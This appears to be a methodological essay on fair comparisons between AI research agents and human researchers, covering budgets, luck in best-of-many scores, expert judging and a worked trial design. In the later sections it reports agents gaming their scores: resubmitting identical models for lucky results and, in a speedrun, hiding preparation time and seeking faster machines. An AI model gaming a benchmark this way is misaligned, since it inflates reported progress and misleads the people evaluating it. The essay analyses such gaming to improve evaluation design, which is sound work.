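Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because people could not iterate. They add that the agents' score is biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have developed stronger ideas. They present the study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The revised version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and its abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

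A chart in the announcement makes the agents' advantage look larger by comparing their best method with the average human idea. For deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82%, which Anthropic describes as only 20% better than the best human proposal. This implies that the best human idea closed about 68%.

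In a separate test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This comparison also somewhat favours the agent, because the 65% is the best of its many attempts on the measure it was trying to improve, and because Anthropic's training had to address more than these ten problems.

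### The same results at equal hours and equal money

Neither study gave the two sides the same resources, but the published figures allow a rough recalculation. It assumes researchers work eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, and an H100 or H200 costs $3 an hour. The August agents each cost about $4 an hour in model use, or about $7 with a processor.

| | April: people | April: agents | August: people, per problem | August: agents, per problem |
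|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112 | 800 | 34 | 240 |
| Cost | $16,800 plus computing | $18,000 | $5,100 | $1,700 |
| Scored attempts | Not reported | Unlimited | 4 on average | About 150 |

In April, two people working for seven eight-hour days cost $16,800. If each also used one processor around the clock for the week, the total is about $17,800, almost exactly what the agents cost. The April result therefore holds when both sides spend the same amount, provided the two authors worked full-time. If they worked only half days, matching their spending would have paid for about half of the agents' 800 hours.

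In the April comparison, the agents worked seven times as many hours as the people, so the result at equal hours is unknown. To match the agents' hours, two researchers would have needed 50 working days and $120,000 in pay. With that much time, the researchers could have moved on from tuning old methods to inventing new ones.

The August agents also had about seven times as many hours, but that study's published times show when the agents took the lead. The 6.4 hours are elapsed time for a team of five agents, or 32 agent-hours. The table compares the agent-hours for each problem with the most time people could have spent on it.

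| Problem | Human ideas | Human hours, at most | Agent-hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 56 | 72.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 48 | 48.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 32 | 37 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 24 | 14 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Social bias | 4 | 32 | 33.5 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 8 | 17.5 |
| Total | 30 | 240 | 223 |

If both sides had worked the same number of hours, the result would have been close to a draw. People would have led on jailbreaks and sycophancy and roughly tied on deception. The agents would have led on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scoring rule. All five human ideas on reward hacking scored zero, so the agents' first method beat them. On social bias and power seeking, no human idea officially scored above zero, so it means little that the agents took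 longer.

These figures are rough. People may have used less than their eight hours, which would make the comparison more favorable to them. The agents' clock also started only with their first idea, after other agents had surveyed the literature, while people had to read the literature within their eight hours. But the agents' hours, unlike the people's, include time spent waiting for training to finish.

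With equal spending, the agents easily win the August comparison. They needed about $220 on average to beat human ideas that cost up to $5,100. This excludes the cost of surveying the literature, monitoring and building the system, but those costs would have to be very large to change the result.

### How much luck there is in a best score

Chen and colleagues' warning about taking the highest of 150 measurements can be made exact. Suppose that every attempt is equally good, but that each measured score differs from the true one by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that one score lies less than z standard deviations above the true value is Φ(z), so the chance that all k scores do is Φ(z)ᵏ. The average of the highest score follows from this:

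expected best score = true score + σ × κₖ, where κₖ = ∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

φ is the normal curve, and κₖ is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of k attempts exceeds the mean. The last column assumes noise of 3 points.

| Attempts | κ | Points gained by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 |

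If every method has a true score of 50, and people make seven attempts while agents make 150, people will report a best score of about 54 on average and agents about 58. The agents will appear to win by nearly 4 points even though their methods are no better. Luck raises the best score mostly in the first few attempts, so doubling the agents' attempts to 300 would add only about 0.7 points.

Noise of 3 points is realistic. The August benchmarks averaged around 200 test examples each, and a model that gets half of 200 questions right has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points. Combining several benchmarks reduces this error, but expressing the result as a share of the remaining gap increases it again, and training runs also vary by chance. Human ideas could benefit less from luck because each was trained three times. If the score was the average of the three runs and all the noise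 came from training, the noise in human scores would be 3/√3 = 1.7 points, and the agents' advantage from luck would grow from 3.9 to 5.6 points.

Luck of this size can't explain the August results. On jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The agents could improve their methods between attempts, and this mattered far more than luck.

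In reality, attempts also differ in quality, so picking the highest score partly picks the better method. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the two effects. If true quality varies with standard deviation s and the noise is σ, then in the simplest case

luck in the best score = κₖ × σ² / √(s² + σ²)

real advantage over the average attempt = κₖ × s² / √(s² + σ²)

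With noise of 3 points:

| Spread in true quality | Best of 7: luck | Best of 7: real advantage | Best of 150: luck | Best of 150: real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.1 | 0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 4 points | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 points | 1.2 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 25.4 |

Most of the benefit of having 150 attempts is real when methods differ a lot, but nearly all of it is luck when they barely differ. The formula treats attempts as independent, but 150 variations on one idea offer fewer real choices than 150 different ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the August agents' methods used the same basic technique.

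### What happens when winners are tested again

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task. In each round, the system kept the best rewrite if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions the system had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, at most 39% of rewrites were real improvements, so judging progress by the system's own scores would often have been wrong.

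Judging a system by the same scores used to choose it can lead to a wrong decision. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions of eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They found that the winner's score can be too optimistic, and that correcting for the selection can change whether a tuned version appears to beat the default. They argue that evaluators should measure how well the whole procedure, with a stated search budget, performs on fresh data.

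Retesting can also reverse a ranking. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) looked for formulas that reward an AI system during training, comparing an adaptive search, which used earlier scores to decide what to try next, with a random one. The best formula from the adaptive search scored 0.707, and the best from the random search scored 0.610. With fresh seeds, all three finalists from the adaptive search scored lower and all three from the random search scored higher, putting the random search ahead by 0.632 to 0.596. Luck in selection explains why the adaptive search's scores fell, but not why the random search's scores rose. The fresh seeds may have suited the random search's formulas better, so even a retest needs enough repeats.

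### Four ways to handle unequal attempts

Organisers can give both sides the same number of scored attempts. Luck then helps both equally, as long as their scores are equally noisy, but this doesn't equalise practice. An agent with seven scored attempts can build its own test, use it to compare hundreds of variations, and submit only the best seven. A researcher probably can't try that many. Organisers can also cap computing to limit these private experiments, or accept them as part of how each side works.

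Equal attempts would have changed the August result. If the agents worked at an even pace, they made at least nine attempts on prompt injection before they passed the best of three human ideas, and more than 40 on jailbreaks before they passed the best of seven. With only as many attempts as people had, the agents would therefore have trailed on all four problems where a human idea scored above zero.

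A stricter version is to give agents only one attempt as well. Each agent would write a proposal within eight hours, without seeing any scores, and the organisers would code and test it as they did the human proposals. This is the right control for a claim that agents have better ideas. For the August study, thirty such proposals would cost under $1,000 in model use. It would be a poor measure of how useful agents are in a laboratory, where they could look at their results.

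In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 fresh runs. These runs ended with about the same scores as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, even though most of the human ideas had scored poorly when tried once. This suggests that the final score depended more on the 150 attempts than on the first idea. It doesn't show that the human ideas were as good as the agents' own, because the agents were free to abandon them and had read the same literature in both cases.

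The proposals for reducing deception support the same conclusion. The best human idea and the agents' best method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The person who wrote the human proposal called its training settings "starting values to tune" but never got the chance to tune them.

Another remedy is to let both sides make as many attempts as they like, have each choose one winner, and then score the winners once on fresh data. This removes the luck and keeps the real improvement. METR did something similar when it reran the agents' NanoGPT solutions, and some of the gains disappeared. If the organisers instead retest three finalists per side and report the best, they bring back some of the bias. The fresh test also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate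 of a system's gain was still off by about 6 points.

The August study kept one benchmark per problem hidden from the agents, and their top methods beat the untrained model on all ten. But the published comparison with people uses the benchmarks the agents had been working to improve their scores on. Scoring the human ideas on the hidden benchmarks as well would have made the comparison fairer.

The most informative remedy is to plot each side's best score, preferably measured on fresh data, against the number of attempts. Readers can then see whether, for example, people lead after one attempt but agents lead after 50, and compare the two sides at the number of attempts that fits their situation. If attempts are independent, the organisers can calculate the curve from a single batch by averaging the best score over many random subsets of each size. If each attempt builds on earlier ones,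 as in both Anthropic studies, they have to repeat the full run several times to see how much the curve varies.

Such a curve would give the result for the equal-money row in this report's first example, where an agent's 64 attempts averaged 45 points and the best scored 70. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of 18 attempts, which would cost as much as the researcher's work, would then average about 64 points. That narrowly beats the researcher's 60, although some of the agent's score might be luck.

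The number of attempts also matters for human baselines. TasteVal, for example, uses the best of at least two human attempts, which gives people a small advantage from luck.

### Is cheap iteration an unfair advantage?

A common reply is that the difference in attempts needs no correction. Agents can try 150 methods for less than the cost of two days of a researcher's time, and a laboratory that uses them gets the benefit. On this view, limiting agents to seven attempts hides much of what they can do. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to sense which ideas will work.

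The reply is right about claims of usefulness. If a company wants a method that reduces deception in a small model, it doesn't matter whether the method came from one brilliant idea or 150 mediocre ones. A study of that question should let the agents iterate, count the cost of every attempt, and retest the winner on fresh data. Retesting removes only the part of the winner's score that came from luck, which wouldn't have benefited a user.

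It doesn't justify stopping people from iterating. Human researchers also improve their work by testing it, and the strongest experts in TasteVal used their early experiments to learn how much results vary by chance. An August study that let both sides iterate might give three researchers a week each on every problem, with an AI assistant to write the code. At $150 an hour, their pay would be $18,000 per problem, or $126,000 for all seven. That is a lot more than the original baseline cost, but the study would test the claim that most readers took from the headlines.

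The reply is also weaker when the score is only a proxy for what people want. More attempts then give an agent more chances to find a method that raises the score without solving the problem. In the August study, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported winner.

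The number of attempts a side can make also depends on how much each experiment costs. The August agents could make 150 attempts at a problem because each took half an hour on one processor, so the training for all 150 cost about $225. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works by itself for days, since each test would take much longer. If one attempt needed 100 processors for a week, it would cost about $50,000, and 150 attempts would cost $7.6 million. Few laboratories would pay that for a single problem, and a researcher who could pick the five attempts most likely to work would save a laboratory more than $7 million.

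## What is scored, and who judges it

Even when people and agents have equal budgets and the same number of attempts, the winner may not have done better research. In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, both earned points only for improving benchmark scores. Good research also requires choosing a good question, noticing that an approach has failed and drawing conclusions that others can rely on. No program scores these things well, so researchers have to ask experts to judge them, and experts are slow, expensive and often disagree.

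### Rating ideas that nobody has tried

Two linked Stanford University studies show how much depends on when experts give their opinion. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers in natural-language processing. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas without knowing the source. The 24 people who did both never reviewed their own ideas. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt language models, because such projects need little computing and others could later carry them out.

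Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as coding or social bias, and the AI system then produced an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by choosing more exciting subjects. Both sides filled in the same template, and a language model then rewrote every proposal in one style. Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell which rewritten proposals came from the AI were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

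The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Si also picked a second set of AI ideas by hand. The 298 reviews gave these averages:

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the AI | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
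| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three main analyses, but its small deficit in feasibility was not significant in any of them.

The writers had not offered their best work. They spent 5.5 hours on average, 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI's ideas were selected as the best from batches of 4,000, although only about 200 in each batch were distinct. The study therefore compared an expert's ordinary idea with the best a model could find among about 200.

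The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well without looking practical.

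### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), put some of these ideas into practice. In it, 43 researchers each turned one idea into a finished project, with code and a short paper. Each chose a topic but received an idea at random, without knowing whether it came from a human (19 cases) or the AI (24 cases). They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they worked for 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, also blinded, wrote 181 reviews of the projects.

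| Score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the AI's advantage disappeared. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. When each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant. Human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but each project received four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent.

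Before the work began, reviewers mostly assumed that a method would succeed. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", one wrote about an AI idea. Once they could see the results, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. Six of the AI's ideas had also called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic evaluations instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

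The AI's scores probably fell partly because the ideas in this sample had scored high by chance at first. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI's ideas in the first study. Chance could therefore explain only about half a point of a fall of almost two. People also spent 17% less time on the AI's ideas than on the human ones, but this probably mattered little, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for the code and for faithfulness to the original idea.

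The model is from 2024, and a newer one might propose ideas that hold up better when carried out. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. The finding about reviewers should last longer. An idea's score before it was carried out only weakly predicted its score afterwards, for both human and AI ideas. Ratings of proposals alone are therefore a poor surrogate for good research, whether the humans or the AI score higher.

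### Tasks with slow or unclear feedback

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success. This works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was right. Models could therefore beat people on most scored tasks while remaining worse at the rest of the job.

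METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. Kinniment and colleagues had found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. Models did worse on the judgment tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the evaluations considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

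The models are improving at this work too. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, model-designed evaluations were clearly below it. Passing the bar evidently does not mean METR would want to use the evaluation. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

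"Useful to METR staff" is a demanding standard, and many evaluations designed by people would fail it too. To show how far the models trail experts, the same staff would have to score human and model designs mixed together, without knowing which were which. Suppose they judged 3 of 20 human designs useful and none of 20 from a model. Even that difference could easily be chance. If the true rate were 15% for both people and the model, all 20 of the model's designs would still fail about 4% of the time. If the true rate for both were 8%, this would happen about 19% of the time.

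### Two open questions and six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of unscored research so far. In this "shadow evaluation", an agent tries to answer the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have learned the answer in training or find it online, and few people are better placed than the authors to judge its work.

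Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, rented processors, full internet access and $3,000 to spend on language models. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

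The authors gave the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the hundreds of hours of experiments the agents had run with almost no help. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ones. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them as soon as a test failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal inside the model could help, which the author who graded the paper called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

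More resources probably would not have rescued the papers, since both agents left over half of their language-model budget unspent. The AI reviewer that read only the finished drafts raised many of the objections the authors later made, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same way, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

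This is good evidence that the agents of summer 2026 fell short of a leading conference's standard. It doesn't compare them with people, because nobody gave a researcher the same question and the same six days. The original authors had worked for months, and a person starting from scratch might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. The AI reviewers raised similar objections, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the low marks. However, those reviewers rejected every paper at the end, so they never showed that they could recognise a good one.

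A human baseline would not be hard to add. Three researchers new to the project could each work on the question for six eight-hour days, for a total of $21,600 at $150 an hour. The original authors would then grade the four papers without knowing which was the agent's. If the researchers' papers also scored 1 or 2, the question was too big for six days.

### Judges who do not know the author

Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that an agent can do research, as Kirgis and colleagues explain, even though reviewers judge papers without knowing the authors. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least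 one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Language models cost less than human judges, but they can favour one side. In the first Stanford study, the best AI judge agreed with the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time, slightly less than the reviewers agreed among themselves. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of AI judges varies greatly between tasks, so evaluators need to check them against human ratings. It also cites a finding that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Such a judge would favour an agent that does sound experiments on a dull idea over a person with an original idea and untidy experiments.

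Human experts are still the best judges of open-ended work, and the Stanford studies show how to use them. The organisers mix both sides' work and give every judge some of each, so that a harsh judge affects both sides. Rewriting all the texts in one style is harder for full papers, because writing is part of the research. The agents' papers in the shadow evaluation were dense and heavily hedged, and one had no figures in its main text, where the original paper had 15. A common style would hide these faults as well as who wrote each paper. The organisers can have one group of judges grade the rewritten papers for substance and another grade the unedited versions for clarity, and accept that the second group may guess who wrote what.

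### The case for automatic scores

Given how unreliable judges are, one can reasonably prefer a number that a program calculates. Kirgis and colleagues themselves say that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. The difference in cost is enormous. In the second Stanford study, human ideas finished 0.56 points ahead in overall quality, which was not significant with 43 projects. The number of projects needed per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size is roughly

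projects per side = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

If projects' average scores vary about as much as the ideas' scores did, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this comes to 72 projects per side. At 103 hours each, the 144 projects would take nearly 15,000 hours of expert work. At the study's pay of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus per project, they would cost about $380,000, not counting reviewers' pay. By comparison, training and scoring one method in Anthropic's August study cost about $1.50.

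Anyone who doubts a claimed speedup can also run the code 40 times, as METR did with the NanoGPT solutions. An expert's judgment of a paper can't be checked this way, because the expert would remember the earlier readings.

Automatic scores are objective in that everyone who runs the scoring program gets about the same number. But someone still chooses what the program measures, and an agent may find cases where that differs from what the organisers wanted.

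### A faster clock without faster training

The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one processor. When agents attempted it in 2026, one model found a real improvement. It trained the network first on shrunken images, which take less time to process, and later switched to full-sized ones. The trick was known from other contests, but nobody had used it in this one.

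The same model also improved its score without making training faster. It prepared data before timing began, although the starting solution did that work during the timed run. It repeatedly resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine, and it let the processor cool before a timed run. Most of its apparent gain disappeared when people reviewed the code and timed it properly. Weaker models tried similar things less often and less cleverly, so their scores needed less correction. A ranking by raw score can therefore partly reflect skill at exploiting the rules.

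These shortcuts need different remedies. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, 15 of which go to preparing data. An agent that moves the preparation outside the timed portion scores 85 seconds, and it will score 85 on every rerun, whatever the random seed. Somebody has to read the code or time the whole job to find the missing 15 seconds. If an agent instead scored 85 seconds because it drew a fast machine, the organisers can remove that advantage by timing everybody on the same machine.

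The same rules have to apply to people, because human contestants also look for anything the rules allow. If an earlier human record excluded preparation time, counting it only for the agent would make the agent look too slow. The organisers should write down what counts before either side starts, then have one person review both sides' winning code without knowing whose it is. If they disallow something they had not anticipated, they should rescore the human solutions under the new rule too.

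Shortcuts of this kind seem to arise mainly when scores are narrow. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' code and logs and found no significant cheating. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence did not support them, which was honest but left them with little to report.

### Whether the result holds up in use

After checking for shortcuts, a study should run a held-out test of the best AI method and the best human method, using a measurement that neither side could see or optimise against while working. Fresh questions remove the luck in a best score, but to show whether a method is useful, the test should also change something the method might depend on, such as the model it trains. One method from Anthropic's April study scored well on small models but gained almost nothing on a production model. The best human method needs the same test, because human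 methods often fail to transfer too.

Scores on set tasks can also differ greatly from performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style time horizons, estimated from models' benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the gap means.

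Ratios this large reflect more than how much benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, and real tasks are often vaguer than benchmark tasks. The human times may also differ between the data sets. METR's come mostly from contractors new to the code. If a job takes a contractor five hours and an employee one, a model that completes it is credited with a five-hour task in one data set and a one-hour task in the other. That could explain a factor of five, but hardly 33. The ratios also don't show that people would do better, because vague instructions slow people down too.

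The most important follow-up is whether anyone still uses the result months later. A study could give each side's best method to an outside team and check after three months whether the team had reproduced the gain and kept the method. In the second Stanford study, several researchers later developed their assigned projects into paper submissions. Counting how many of those submissions began with human ideas and how many with AI ideas would be an easy measure of this kind, though with 43 projects it could detect only a large difference.

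Few studies can follow up every result, but they can score all results automatically and have experts judge a sample. Suppose that automatic scoring credits the agent with 100 improvements and a group of researchers with 80. Blinded experts examine 20 from each side, chosen at random, and accept 12 of the agent's and 17 of the researchers'. If the samples are typical, the agent made about 60 real improvements and the researchers 68, which puts the researchers ahead. With only 20 checks per side, each acceptance rate is uncertain by 15 to 20 percentage points, so the organisers would need to check more results before announcing the reversal, though far fewer than all 180.

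How much this matters for automating AI research depends on how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. Nobody has measured this split, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what it is. If most progress comes from faster training runs and better benchmark results, agents could speed it up considerably while still writing papers that experts reject. But an agent could win every speedrun and still leave the hardest part to people if progress depends on occasional new ideas that would not have scored well on any existing measure.

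## A worked design for one claim

Suppose a laboratory wants to announce that its AI research agent improves small language models better than experienced researchers do. This claim and the budgets, prices, spreads of scores and results below are invented. A real study would estimate the spreads from a pilot.

### What would count as better

In each task, people and agents receive a small language model that has had only its basic training, and they try to improve one ability, such as arithmetic, writing code or translating Swahili. The original model scores 0 and a strong solution that the organisers prepared beforehand scores 1, so an attempt that beats that solution scores above 1. Participants see their scores on one set of questions while they work. At the end, each submits one model, and the organisers test it once on held-out questions to determine the final score.

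The estimand is the agent's average held-out score minus the researchers' average, across tasks of this kind, when each attempt has 40 H100 hours. The researchers have trained language models for at least three years and work for 40 hours without AI. If an attempt ends early, its last saved model is scored. If there is none, the score is 0.

The laboratory will call the agent better only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference lies above 0.1, which is a tenth of the distance from the supplied model to the organisers' solution. It chose this margin because a research director would not reorganise a team for a smaller lead, and because repeating the same training with different random seeds might move a score by 0.05. A claim that the agent is as good as researchers would need a non-inferiority margin instead.

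### Four arms

An arm of a trial is a group that works under one set of conditions. This study has four:

- people alone, who use no AI;
- AI-assisted people, who have the same hours and processors and can also use the agent being tested;
- the agent at equal compute, with the same H100 hours as the people and one experiment at a time;
- the agent at equal money, which can spend what an AI-assisted person's attempt costs in any way it likes.

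Each pair of arms tests a different version of the claim.

| Claim | Comparison | Matched | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets more out of the same experiments than researchers do | Agent at equal compute and people alone | H100 hours, experiments at once, scored attempts | Tokens, working hours, time to finish |
| The agent is the better buy | Agent at equal money and AI-assisted people | Total cost of an attempt | Machines, number of tries, time to finish |
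| AI helps researchers with this work | AI-assisted people and people alone | Working hours, H100 hours, kind of researcher | Access to AI |
| Researchers still add something to the agent | AI-assisted people and agent at equal compute | H100 hours, version of the agent | Human hours, cost |
| The agent does better with a larger budget | Agent at equal money and agent at equal compute | Version of the agent | Budget |

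The laboratory must choose one main comparison before it starts. If it tests all five at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false finding could be as high as 25%. The laboratory's headline claim is about the agent's ability, so it chooses the comparison in the first row.

For a study with eight tasks, the organisers recruit six qualified researchers per task and draw lots to decide which three may use AI. The comparison between researchers with and without AI is the only randomised one in the study.

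*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) collects 33 recommendations for trials that randomly give some people access to AI. They apply directly only to the two human arms. One recommendation is to measure people's expertise and their skill with AI before randomly assigning them to groups, and to balance the groups on both.

Skill with AI can change the result substantially. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. One expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. If many people in the AI-assisted arm have hardly used agents, the study will underestimate what a current research team can do. Both human arms should get a practice task of the same length.

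Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, which is the comparison group inside one study, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing results between studies or over time. In this design, the people-alone arm is the control for the AI-assisted arm, and later studies could use it as a baseline for newer agents.

### A ledger for each attempt

The organisers keep a ledger of the resources each attempt may use. An hour of researcher or staff time costs $150, and an hour on an H100 costs $3.

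| Per attempt | People alone | AI-assisted people | Agent, equal compute | Agent, equal money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's working time | 40 hours | 40 hours | None | None |
| Staff time to start and watch the agent | None | None | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| H100 hours | 40 | 40 | 40 | 720 |
| Experiments at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | Up to 8 |
| Tokens | None | $240 | $200 | $3,600 |
| Scored attempts | 20 | 20 | 20 | No limit |
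| Start to finish | Up to 3 weeks | Up to 3 weeks | About 2 days | About 4 days |
| Total cost | $6,120 | $6,360 | $470 | $6,360 |

With equal budgets, the agent gets 18 times as much computing as a person. It could make 18 separate attempts of 40 H100-hours each or put everything into one long project. Because it can check its score as often as it likes, its best score during the work will be partly luck. The held-out test removes that luck. The other three arms allow equal numbers of scored attempts.

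The study records tokens in the equal-compute arm but doesn't limit them, because the main claim is about what the agent does with a fixed amount of experimenting. The $200 is an expected figure.

The organisers also need a second copy of the ledger to record what people and agents actually used. Suppose the AI-assisted people spend $900 on tokens instead of $240. Their attempts then cost $7,020, and an agent with a budget of $6,360 has about 9% less than the people it is meant to match. The simplest solution is to run the human arm first and set the agent's budget from the average actually spent.

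### Keeping AI out of one arm

Researchers in the people-alone arm can easily use AI on their phones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that people in a control group may use AI "after hours". This is a serious problem for a 40-hour attempt, which nobody can finish in one supervised sitting. Ordinary web searches are also a problem, because search engines increasingly include AI-written answers.

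Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who suggested several ways to prevent or detect unauthorised AI use. Organisers can supply restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network and schedule the two groups at different times so that they don't meet. After the study, they can let participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for good scores make cheating more tempting.

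Suppose AI adds 0.2 to a researcher's score, and six of the 24 people in the people-alone arm secretly use it. The arm's average rises by 6/24 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the agent's lead looks smaller than it is by half the margin. Dropping those six people might introduce a different error, because people who were doing badly may be the most tempted to cheat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and adding a second analysis that allows for people who broke the rules.

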